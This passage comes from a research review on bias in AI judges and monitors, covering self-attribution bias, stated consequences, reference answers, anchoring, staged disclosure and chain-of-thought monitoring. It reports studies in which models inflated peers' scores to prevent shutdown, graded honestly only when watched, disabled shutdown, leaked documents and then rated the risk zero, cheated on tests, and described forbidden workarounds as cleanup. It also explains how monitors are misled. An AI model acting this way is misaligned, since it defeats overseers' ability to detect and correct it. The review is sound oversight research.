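In a second study, the judges marked 90 texts written by models from the same three companies. With a neutral filename, Sol favoured its own family's texts by 0.34 points and Argon by 0.55, while Sonnet marked its family's texts down by 0.28. Naming the family correctly in the filename, instead of naming a rival, added only 0.02 points for Sol and 0.16 for Argon, with no clear effect for Sonnet. As in the medical study, the text mattered more than the label. Popov had to include the filenames in the prompt, so they may work differently in practice. In a small check with one text, uploading the file reversed Sonnet's preference for the Claude label.

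Khullar and colleagues, whose main result concerns position, also tested the effect of explicitly stating who wrote an insecure patch. A monitor's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the monitor, to another model or to nobody.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Half a point out of 10 is 5% of the scale, and the 0.43-point shift Chae and colleagues found is about 7% of their scale. Khullar and colleagues consider the effect of a label weak partly because position had a much larger effect.

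The wording of the label probably matters too. "Your own" explicitly identifies the work as the judge's, whereas "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge recognizes that name as its own. A model's name also has a reputation attached, which may bias any judge for or against the work.

Answer Rank Bias can't detect the effect of a shared reputation. Suppose all eight medical judges moved Claude Opus 5 up one place when they saw its name. Opus's ranking of itself and the other judges' ranking of it would shift by the same amount, so the difference between them would not change. The change of -0.094 therefore shows that names did not add to self-preference, but names could still have changed which model won.

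The judges also had different amounts of information. Those in the medical study compared eight full answers and already favoured their own when no names were shown. The judges of story elements saw one selection at a time, with no prose or correct answer to guide them, so a label could influence them more.

### Judging work in the conversation that produced it

A coding agent reviewing its own patch doesn't need a label to identify the author, because the patch is already in the conversation. Khullar and colleagues call the resulting leniency self-attribution bias. It differs from self-preference in that the judge and the work stay the same and only the presentation changes.

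They used AUROC to measure how well a model's ratings separated patches that passed a set of tests from patches that failed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

The figure was 0.99 when the model saw its patches in a new conversation, as material from the user. It fell to 0.89 when the model rated a patch in the same turn it wrote it, and to 0.92 when it rated the patch one turn later. At 0.89, the model put about 11 pairs in 100 in the wrong order instead of one. Leniency raised the ratings of bad patches more than those of good ones, so the ratings became less useful as well as higher.

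The effect on safety can be larger. In one experiment, researchers planted instructions to do something insecure in the code's comments, and kept the patches in which the agent obeyed. Self-attribution made a monitor five times more likely to approve such a patch in one setting. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Letting a model reason more did not reliably help.

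The format of the conversation doesn't fully explain the bias, because the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when a different model rated the patches from the same positions in the conversation. The bias was strongest when the model had itself written what it was judging, though in some computer-use tasks it also appeared when the researchers had supplied the actions.

This makes the bias easy to overlook. A team that tests its monitor on a fixed set of other people's patches could measure 0.99, then deploy it in a coding agent that reviews its own work and get 0.89. A proper paired test has to use patches the agent has just written, with each one rated both in the original conversation and in a new one.

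A trial needs a second assessor to keep surgeons from assessing their own patients, but a team using a model only has to start a new conversation. Teams may still be tempted to ask for the assessment in the same conversation, since this is simple to set up and saves the cost of processing the material again.

### Telling a judge what its verdict will cause

Trialists sometimes hide a study's purpose from assessors. The nearest equivalent for an AI judge is to hide what will happen to the model it is judging. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters, using 1,520 fixed responses to questions from three benchmarks. The responses included safe answers, subtly harmful answers, openly harmful answers and refusals.

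Three judges labelled each response safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline instructions mentioned no consequences. Of the other three, one added that low scores would lead to retraining, another that they would lead to permanent removal from service, and the third that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

The headline result is a drop of 9.8 percentage points in unsafe verdicts. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses from one benchmark unsafe at baseline and 23.3% when the instructions mentioned deployment, a difference of about 15 responses out of 150. Two larger drops occurred on flawed responses from a benchmark of general quality. Unsafe verdicts fell by 12.5 points for another judge, DeepSeek-V3, across 80 responses, and by 30 points for DeepSeek-R1 across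 only about ten.

The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two safety benchmarks, but their detailed results average only 0.3 to 2.6 points. All of these averages are still towards leniency. On the second safety benchmark, however, the same DeepSeek model became slightly stricter when the instructions mentioned deployment, so the 9.8-point drop is a poor guide to what another team should expect.

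The deployment result is also puzzling, because a judge that takes consequences into account should be stricter if its approval will put a model in front of millions of people. Gupta and colleagues suggest that mentioning any high stakes may trigger a tendency to avoid conflict.

A simpler possibility is that the extra text itself changed the verdicts. The baseline instructions were one short sentence, while the others added a paragraph headed "important context" about safety monitoring or deployment. The experiment had no placebo, such as a paragraph of similar length and tone that mentioned no consequences. It therefore shows that these instructions changed some verdicts, but not that the judges were responding to what would happen to the model.

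Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments for signs that it had considered the stakes. They found none and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. But they searched only for keywords, and only in one model. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear occasionally in reasoning about harmful content, so a count of zero may mean that the search did not work properly.

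All three judges are open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models, but related work suggests that the problem persists. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* had a model score another AI agent's work. A company document said that any agent scoring below a threshold would be shut down, and an honest score would have fallen below it.

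*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted in some way to protect another model. The methods included making deliberate errors and disabling the shutdown process. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models inflated the scores of weak peers to keep them above the threshold. Some also pretended to grade accurately when they thought people were watching.

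The models were working as agents in a scenario where an honest score directly threatened another agent's survival, which is different from giving a judge a one-sentence notice. The result shows that newer models can act on a stated consequence, but not how much an ordinary notice would shift their verdicts.

### Choosing a remedy

Deleting a statement, opening a new conversation and using a different judge each solve different problems.

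| What could sway the judge | Delete the statement | Open a new conversation | Change the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label naming the author | Yes | Only if the label stays behind | Unreliable |
| A familiar style | No | No | Helps, if the new judge is from another family |
| Its own work in the conversation | No | Yes | Usually |
| A stated consequence | Yes | Only if the new instructions omit it | Unreliable |

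Labels are easy to remove when a team wants to compare models fairly. But Popov's judges scored texts with no author's name differently from texts with one, so if some patches carry a name and others don't, the missing names could also affect the comparison. These results suggest giving every file the same neutral name.

Style is the hardest clue to hide because it is part of the work. Short of rewriting the text, the best option is a judge from a company whose models are not in the comparison. If every major family is competing, Ansari and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several families, with each judge's results reported separately. The team could also exclude each judge's verdicts on models from its own family.

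Asking judges a different question may help a little. Yang and colleagues asked strongly biased judges to compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then take a majority vote. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%, so most of it remained.

When a coding agent reviews its own patches, starting the review in a new conversation addresses self-attribution bias, but the agent may still prefer its own style. Having a model from another family review the patches in a new conversation addresses both problems.

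A judge's instructions should leave out the consequences of its verdict. If approving a bad patch would do serious harm, the team can ask the reviewer for a score and raise the score needed for the patch to go live, without telling the reviewer the stakes. Hiding the stakes is harder with a monitor that can block an action, since it can work out for itself what a bad verdict will do.

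## Reference answers and earlier opinions: withholding them or revealing them late

Code reviewers lose little when a team hides the name of a patch's author, but withholding a reference answer deprives them of information that helps them tell whether the work is right. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, judges gave high ratings to known-correct answers 73.3% of the time when they had to rely on their own knowledge, and 97.5% of the time when they could see the correct answer.

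An overseer given the answer may stop checking anything else. This does no harm if the team only wants to know whether a final result is right, since comparing it with the reference is enough to tell. But it matters if the team wants to know whether the reasoning is sound, or wants a second opinion that can catch mistakes in the first.

### Checking physics with and without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested which of these jobs a reference answer helps with. They took 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for AI models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions.

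The researchers recorded whether each solution's final answer was correct and which step, if any, was the first to contain a false claim. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and a pair of AI models debated all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing who had proposed which label. In the final labels, 130 solutions had a correct answer and no false step, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer despite a false step.

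Those 24 matter most for oversight, because a monitor that checks only the final answer will pass every one. Part of one question was whether a resonance frequency of a violin rises or falls when a player puts a mute on the bridge. The model correctly answered that it falls, but its argument was about the amplitude of the resonance, a different quantity.

Eight monitors, ranging from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, looked for the first false step under six conditions:

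- No answer: the monitor saw only the problem and the solution.
- Unverified answer: it also saw the reference answer, with a warning that this might be wrong.
- Certified answer: the prompt described the same answer as known to be correct, and added that a solution can reach a correct answer through a false step.
- Late answer: the monitor gave a verdict without the answer, then saw the certified answer and could revise.
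- Reconsideration only: the monitor gave a verdict without the answer, then had a chance to revise it with no new information.
- One step at a time: the monitor judged each step without seeing later steps or the reference answer.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a monitor flagged and the share of sound solutions that it passed. Guessing or flagging everything scores 0.5. The researchers also counted how often a monitor named the step where a flawed solution first went wrong.

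| What the monitor saw | Balanced accuracy | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| Unverified answer | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| Certified answer | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Late answer | 0.783 | 41.8% |
| One step at a time | 0.614 | 19.6% |

The monitors' balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796 with certification, but a simple program that never reads the working, and flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the reference, would score 0.888 on the same solutions. It would catch all 83 wrong answers and raise no false alarms, but it would miss all 24 solutions that have a correct answer but contain a false step.

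The monitors' improvement followed the same pattern. Certification raised the proportion of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a correct answer but a false step, the proportion flagged fell by 8.3 points, from about 52% to 44%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so this result is no evidence that certification helped and does not establish that it hurt. On solutions with correct answers alone, balanced accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.586 to 0.597.

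Twenty-four solutions is a small number, and the lead author had to settle the labels of 16. Most of the errors in these solutions were minor. Eight were in a line of reasoning the model later abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not change the result. Only two solutions, including the one about the violin, lacked a valid argument for their answer. The people and models who set the labels could also see the reference answer, so they may have missed subtle errors in solutions that agreed with it. None of the solutions came from a model trying to deceive its monitor.

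A study of AI tutors also suggests that a correct answer can hide bad reasoning. A pupil who works out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and then adding a minus sign gets the correct answer, −3, but the same method fails for (−5) − (−8). Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, gave Gemini 3 Flash flawed solutions to competition maths problems. It detected the flaw in 93.5% of those with a wrong final answer and 83% of those with a correct one. This supports the idea that monitors rely on the conclusion, but the study compared different solutions, so it can't show what withholding a reference answer would do.

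### When the certified answer is false

Yeadon and colleagues have stronger evidence from an experiment that kept each solution the same and changed only the answer certified as correct. They told seven of the monitors that the wrong final answers in 82 solutions were known to be correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when they saw the true answers (95% CI 60.2 to 71.1), and 38.9 points less often than when they saw no reference answer.

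Without a reference answer, the monitors often found the error, and in 177 cases they named the exact step where a solution first went wrong. They passed the solution in 98 of those cases (55.4%) when the certificate matched its wrong answer, but in only two when the certificate gave the true answer.

Stronger monitors were no less vulnerable to the false reference. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of these solutions with no reference but 19.2% with the false one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84.1% to 26.8%.

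In the reverse swap, the researchers certified a wrong answer for 50 sound solutions, and flagging rose by 58.0 points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor reported an error at a step in the middle of the working, although the reference labels listed none there. A person reading the monitor's report would see a specific criticism of the physics, with no sign that a mismatched answer had prompted it.

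Some of this deference is reasonable, because the prompt told the monitors that the certified answer was correct, and a solution that reaches a correct answer is less likely to contain an error. But reference answers are sometimes wrong outside experiments too. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions closely and judged the reference answers to 16 of them incorrect or physically defective. They corrected the answers they used in the main study, but most users of a benchmark would not.

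A team that wants to measure how well a monitor checks reasoning should therefore withhold the answer, or at least report results without it. Otherwise the team will overestimate how well the monitor would do on a problem nobody has solved. A reference solution that includes the steps may be safer than a bare answer, since the monitor can compare them. Imran and Bulathwela report that preliminary experiments with such references looked promising, but give no figures.

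### Seeing someone else's verdict

An earlier opinion is weaker evidence than a certified answer, but an overseer can also rely on it instead of checking. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was good enough to accept. Some prompts included a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew that score at random from values below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

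Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores when shown the note. The drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accepted texts 22 percentage points less often. A warning to disregard the note did not reduce the overall effect in the one combination of model and task where the researchers tried it.

In closer tests of a few models, adding the note affected marks much more than changing the low score in it. The judges may have been reacting mainly to learning that an earlier attempt had failed. The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number. It also never used a high previous score, so it doesn't show whether one would raise marks by as much.

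Code review was the least affected of the four kinds of task, with an average drop of 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the others. This is mildly reassuring for AI code reviewers, but only five of the texts were code reviews. Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested judges on real, human-labelled classification data from industry. In that test, showing a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and changed 10% of correct judgments to the wrong label.

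The direction of such an effect is hard to predict when the earlier opinions come from several agents. Guerra and colleagues had judges rate the same answer with and without seeing the six peer opinions the answering agent had read. Some judges' reactions to those opinions made the peers' influence on the agent look larger, and others' made it look smaller.

Breast cancer screening offers a much larger test of second opinions. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group arbitrates. Some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second and others do not. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices using records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres.

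When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 69.8% of the time if blinded and 74.7% if not. For every 1,000 such women, about 49 more would get a second vote for recall if the second reader could see the first vote, and at most centres those women would skip arbitration. When the first reader did not recall the woman, blinding made almost no difference (2.33% against 2.32%), so second readers seem to have been influenced only by decisions to recall.

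Centres that blinded the second reader recalled slightly fewer women after arbitration (3.96% against 4.16%), and more of the women they recalled had cancer (22.1% against 20.6%). They did not detect significantly more cancers. The centres were not randomly assigned to blinding, and first readers at the centres with blinding also recalled fewer women (5.09% against 5.35%). First readers had no earlier decision to copy, so part of the difference probably comes from the centres themselves. Results were similar within the six centres that used both practices, which makes it less likely that differences between centres explain the whole difference in results.

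Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch study in which blinding raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3% and the proportion of cancers caught by screening from 75.5% to 83.1%. False alarms also increased. The Dutch programme had no arbitration and recalled every woman the readers disagreed about. Blinding produces more disagreements, so its effect depends on how a programme handles them.

A team with two AI reviewers faces the same choice. If a person settles disagreements, hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer will send that person more cases. If any single rejection blocks a patch, hiding the first verdict will probably catch more bad patches but also block more good ones.

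The person who settles a disagreement could also be blinded. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (2018) describes a study of chest X-rays in which a third radiologist read disputed images independently, without knowing what the dispute was about, and cast the deciding vote. This reduced errors by 37%.

Two AI reviewers may make the same mistakes even when neither sees the other's verdict, because copies of one model, or models from the same family, are likely to share blind spots. Blinding can't fix this. The problem is probably smaller with two radiologists, who share some training but are different people.

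### Judges who know which answer the AI favours

People who check an AI system's work usually know what it concluded. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how this knowledge affects the checkers' own research. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers.

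The participants first estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and gave a new estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and estimated again. Half also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4 to help them evaluate its answer.

GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer without checking it. Their research often failed to expose GPT-4's mistakes. On average, their confidence in its answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right.

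The participants' explanations fit well with confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Several had found nothing that specifically contradicted GPT-4 and took this as support for its answer. The AI-written lists probably did little to stop this. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought on average only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

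But every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research. Without a group that researched the same questions without seeing the answer, the study can't show how much of the added confidence came from knowing it. Some questions may have misled non-experts who researched them honestly, even if they hadn't seen the answer. The questions were also far outside the participants' expertise, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker in expert judges.

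One possible remedy is to hide which answer the AI favours. Debate is a proposed form of AI oversight in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Recchia and colleagues say the ideal judge has no prior leaning and does not know which answer the model favours. In a smaller experiment of theirs, 192 people consulted GPT-3.5 about similar questions. Those who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than GPT-3.5 alone (75%). Those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. The arguments may therefore have reduced the loss in accuracy, but there is no sign that they made people more accurate than the AI they were checking.

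### Committing before the answer arrives

An overseer does not have to choose between seeing a useful fact and judging without it. It can do both, in that order. This is staged disclosure:

1. Commit. The overseer examines the work without the fact and gives a verdict, a reason and a level of confidence.
2. Record. The team stores all of this where the overseer can't change it.
3. Reveal. The overseer sees the fact.
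4. Revise. It keeps or changes its verdict and explains any change.
5. Compare. The team checks how often verdicts change when it asks for a second look without revealing anything.

The comparison is necessary because models often change a judgment simply because someone asks them to reconsider. The effect of the fact itself is:

effect of the fact = proportion of verdicts changed after the reveal − proportion changed after a request to reconsider

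The procedure comes from forensic science. A DNA sample from a crime scene can be ambiguous, especially if it is degraded or mixes DNA from several people. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may read the ambiguous parts as a match. In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed that analysts first interpret the crime-scene sample alone and write down which genetic variants would include or exclude a person. If the sample should contain the victim's DNA, the analyst sees the victim's profile next. The analyst sees the suspect's profile last, after the laboratory has calculated how common a matching profile would be. A case manager who knows the details of the investigation controls what the analyst sees.

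Under that proposal, analysts could still change their first interpretation as much as they liked if they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive because a documented change can be just as biased as an undocumented one. They suggested limiting the number of changes, or letting analysts add to their first interpretation but not delete from it. Another option was to base the limits on the analyst's initial confidence. Revising a tentative judgment is easy to justify, but a laboratory might require a blind review by another analyst before allowing a confident judgment to be reversed, or might forbid the reversal.

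These proposals rested more on general psychology than on evidence from working laboratories. The biologist Jeffrey Wells, replying to Krane and colleagues, pointed out that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, or how to tell whether the procedure had helped. Krane and colleagues answered that it would be foolish to assume that DNA analysts were immune to such a common human tendency. Another critic, Brent Ostrum, found that several of the studies they cited had tested students, and that the two that tested qualified fingerprint experts had only five and six participants.

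Later research has added more examples. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* lists similar effects in toxicology, bloodstain analysis and other fields. It also cites an early finding that fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own past judgments after hearing of a confession or an alibi. These findings are good evidence that context can sway examiners, but they do not show that staged disclosure prevents errors.

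*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) reports that in April 2024 an Oregon court excluded evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusion, because the second examiner already knew that conclusion. When there are several facts to reveal, Dror recommends showing the evidence itself first, then the other information, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. In this order, a code reviewer would see the patch first, then the test results, and another reviewer's opinion last, if at all.

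The physics study directly tested staged disclosure on AI monitors in its late-answer condition, where the monitors saw the answer only after committing to a verdict. They then flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the previously passed solutions with a correct answer and a false step. The late answer, like the early one, therefore mostly helped them check the conclusion.

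The answer also led the monitors to withdraw flags. Compared with monitors that only reconsidered, they withdrew 41.4 percentage points more of their flags on sound solutions, where withdrawing was right. On solutions with a correct answer but a false step, where withdrawing was wrong, the difference was 18.9 points. On average, the monitors could partly tell a good objection from a bad one, but Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B could not and withdrew flags about as readily in both cases.

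Judged by final verdicts alone, revealing the answer late was not clearly better than showing it at the start. Balanced accuracy was slightly lower, but the monitors found the exact false step slightly more often. They flagged about 49% of the 24 solutions with hidden errors, compared with 44% when they had an early certificate and 52% when they had no answer. These differences amount to one or two solutions for a typical monitor.

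The main advantage of staged disclosure is that it preserves the monitor's first verdict. Seeing the answer at the start may keep a monitor from ever forming an objection. If the monitor gives its verdict first, any objection stays on record, and someone can follow it up even if the monitor later withdraws it. Following up every withdrawn objection would take a lot of work, though, because monitors without an answer wrongly flagged about a third of the sound solutions on average.

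The overseer also has to work on the question before giving a first verdict. Recchia and colleagues asked participants for an estimate before they had seen GPT-4's answer or done any research. Those estimates were on average little better than a coin toss, so there was hardly any independent judgment to preserve. Under staged disclosure, the participants would have done their research before giving an estimate, and only then seen GPT-4's answer.

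### A code reviewer and its test results

Suppose a website accepts empty passwords, and an agent has written a patch to fix this. The reviewer reads the bug report and the patch, but not the automated test results. It approves or rejects the patch, names any line it objects to, and states its confidence. The team's software stores the verdict, then shows the reviewer the test results and asks for a final verdict.

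Test results, like a certified answer, are strong evidence about part of the work, such as whether an empty password still opens an account. But passing tests don't rule out faults that no test checks for. The patch might block empty passwords and also write every user's password to a log file.

| First verdict | Test results | Final verdict | What the revision suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Fail | Reject | The reviewer missed a fault. If it can now explain the failure from the code, the results helped it to look. If it only repeats that a test failed, the test did all the work. |
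| Approve | Fail | Approve | The reviewer is ignoring evidence, unless it can show that the test itself is faulty. |
| Reject | Pass | Approve | The results may have answered the objection, or the reviewer may have deferred to them. It depends on whether any test covers the line it objected to. |
| Reject | Pass | Reject | The reviewer is judging independently of the results. It could be right about an untested fault, or just stubborn. |
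| Reject | Fail | Reject, for a new reason | The failure may have drawn attention away from a separate fault that is still there. |

If the reviewer approves a patch and the tests pass, its verdict will normally stay the same. The team should still check the reviewer's confidence. It can reasonably become more confident about the login code, which the tests cover, but not about how the patch handles logs.

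A single withdrawn rejection is hard to interpret, so the team needs a batch of patches with known faults. It might use 400 patches that all pass their tests, of which 200 are sound and 200 have a fault that the tests do not cover. Before seeing any test results, the reviewer rejects 60 of the sound patches and 140 of the faulty ones. The team then makes two copies of each conversation. In one, the reviewer sees the passing tests, and in the other, it only has a chance to reconsider.

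| | Rejected at first | Withdrawn after passing tests | Withdrawn after reconsidering only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound patches | 60 | 36 | 12 |
| Faulty patches | 140 | 56 | 14 |

Showing the reviewer the test results removed 24 more false alarms than reconsideration alone, but also 42 more correct objections. A team that looked only at the sound patches would think the results had made its reviewer more accurate. A team that omitted the control would attribute all 56 lost correct objections to the results, when 14 would have disappeared anyway.

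Like other paired tests, this control is easy to run on a model because both copies start from the same conversation. But if their outputs vary randomly, the team will need many patches or repeated runs.

The reviewer's own first verdict is also an earlier opinion, and having given it may make the reviewer less likely to revise it. Both copies have this problem, so the comparison between them is still fair, but their final verdicts may stay closer to their first ones than they should. The team can check this by giving the patch and the test results to a new session that has not seen the first verdict.

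In everyday use, the team could let the reviewer withdraw an objection only if the reviewer names the test that addresses it. Successful logins, for example, would not be grounds for withdrawing an objection about passwords in a log file. Following a suggestion by Dror and colleagues, the team could also send any reversal of a confident rejection to another reviewer, who sees the patch but neither of the first reviewer's verdicts.

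## Whether overseers should read the agent's reasoning

Besides the patch, a reviewer could read the reasoning that the agent wrote before acting. This reasoning is harder to deal with than a test result because it can be both evidence about the patch and an argument for it. An agent that can't find the cause of the empty-password bug might write that it will make the program recognise the test and return the expected result, and a reviewer should see that. But the agent might also write that the login library already rejects empty passwords, and a reviewer who believes this may stop looking for problems even if the claim is false.

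Whether an overseer should see the agent's reasoning depends on how its verdict will be used. A monitor usually benefits from reading the reasoning. A grader generally should not see it, even if seeing it would make the grades more accurate, because training on those grades could change what the agent writes in its reasoning.

### What reasoning adds for a monitor

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes visibility, faithfulness and monitorability, which are easy to confuse. Reasoning is visible if an observer can read it. It is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output. A behaviour such as cheating is monitorable if a monitor can detect it more accurately than some baseline. Monitorability matters most to an overseer, and a team can measure it without determining whether the reasoning is faithful.

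The natural baseline is a monitor that sees only what the agent did:

uplift = score with actions and reasoning − score with actions alone

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes this comparison with the tests from *Monitoring monitorability*, the company's 2025 paper. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Depending on the test, the question is whether a hint planted by the researchers influenced the answer, which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The monitor sees the first model's reasoning, its actions, or both.

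The score multiplies two rates:

score = share of true cases flagged × share of other cases passed

Suppose a monitor that sees only the agent's actions flags 50% of cheating runs and passes 90% of honest ones. Multiplying the two rates gives a score of 0.45. When the monitor also sees the agent's reasoning, it flags 80% of cheating runs and passes 85% of honest ones, which gives a score of 0.68 and an uplift of 0.23. A monitor that flags every run scores 0 by this measure, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

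In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the agent's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions, and longer reasoning generally helped more. An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-4o, with no special training, was very effective at spotting cheating in the reasoning of a more advanced model. The agents had to complete programs so that all the tests passed, and they often wrote out their plans to subvert the task. OpenAI reports that during training the agents discovered two exploits that worked in nearly all of the environments. A team can therefore also use a monitor's alarms to find tasks that need repair.

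Reading an agent's reasoning helps least when the action alone is incriminating. OpenAI expects a monitor that sees only actions to catch many highly destructive acts, but not an agent that deliberately does badly on a test, since this looks the same as a lack of ability. In code review, an overseer can reject a patch that disables the login check without reading the agent's reasoning, but might need the reasoning to tell whether a patch that writes passwords to a log file was a mistake or deliberate.

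A final answer often leaves out what the reasoning reveals. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight models misleading hints and looked for any acknowledgement that the hint had influenced them. An overseer who read only the answer would miss the acknowledgement in 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning contained one. In 11.8% of the influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint's influence, so access to the reasoning would not have helped.

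The benefit of reading the reasoning also seems to be shrinking. GPT-6 Astra was easier to monitor from its actions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor from its reasoning, and generally harder from both together. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that often omitted the evidence a monitor needed, and some runs had almost no reasoning. Astra can also do more without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated Astra's time horizon on maths problems under this condition at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

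A team should therefore measure uplift again for each new model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some comparison of monitoring with and without reasoning. Their tasks, conditions and metrics differ too much to compare the companies directly.

### When more text makes a monitor worse

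An ideal monitor would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever was useless. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, express this mathematically. They compare an ideal monitor that reads the task and the reasoning with one that reads only the task, which is a weaker baseline than actions:

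0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 × I)

Here I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the property of interest, given the task. It measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about, say, whether the patch cheats. If I is zero, reading the reasoning can't help, even if the reasoning predicts a good deal else about the patch. An agent's thoughts on variable names, for example, could predict much of its code without revealing whether the code cheats.

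Real monitors fall short of this ideal because they misread what the reasoning implies about the output or misjudge the output itself. Anwar and colleagues expect the second error to dominate with current models. They cite cases of the advocacy problem, in which misleading rationalisations distracted monitors.

Showing an overseer too much text can also make it less accurate. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that monitors often performed better with less information. The paper proposes having one model extract the relevant excerpts and another score them. With GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor, this raised detection of sabotaged code by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method. The filtering helped more when the reasoning was longer. In other settings, the method did about as well as the alternatives or better. GPT-4.1-mini is a small,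 old model, and stronger monitors may cope better with long transcripts.

In OpenAI's tests, the wording of the agents' reasoning led monitors to both false alarms and missed violations, even though nobody had asked the agents to hide anything. Some of Sol's honest runs looked suspicious because it had tried a shortcut and then undone it. Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more often said that it was bypassing a rule. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment. In tests where agents do try to escape detection, monitoring can also fail when the reasoning is the main clue, as Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*.

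These problems suggest that reviewers should trust an agent's admissions more than its reassurances. An agent has little reason to say falsely that it is cheating, so an admission is strong evidence, while a statement that its patch is safe needs checking. Under staged disclosure, the reviewer would judge the patch and the commands before reading the reasoning. The reviewer could then raise an alarm based on the reasoning alone, but could withdraw one only after confirming in the code something that the reasoning pointed out. This would protect the reviewer from persuasion but cause some false alarms, such as those from shortcuts that the agent considered and dropped. No published experiment seems to have tested this rule.

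### Why a grader should not see the reasoning

Trialists blind assessors to protect their judgement, but the main purpose of hiding an agent's reasoning from a grader is to preserve that reasoning as evidence. This would still apply even if the grader were perfectly fair and seeing the reasoning made its scores more accurate.

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, and training makes the whole of each high-scoring attempt more likely, including the reasoning that came before the patch. Suppose a patch earns 10 points if it passes the tests, and an honest fix passes 40% of the time. A patch that cheats by recognising the tests always passes, and the grader can't tell from the code that it cheats. If the grader can read the reasoning, it deducts 8 points whenever the agent admits to cheating.

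| What the agent does | Average reward, reasoning hidden from grader | Average reward, reasoning shown to grader |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts an honest fix | 4 | 4 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 10 | 2 |
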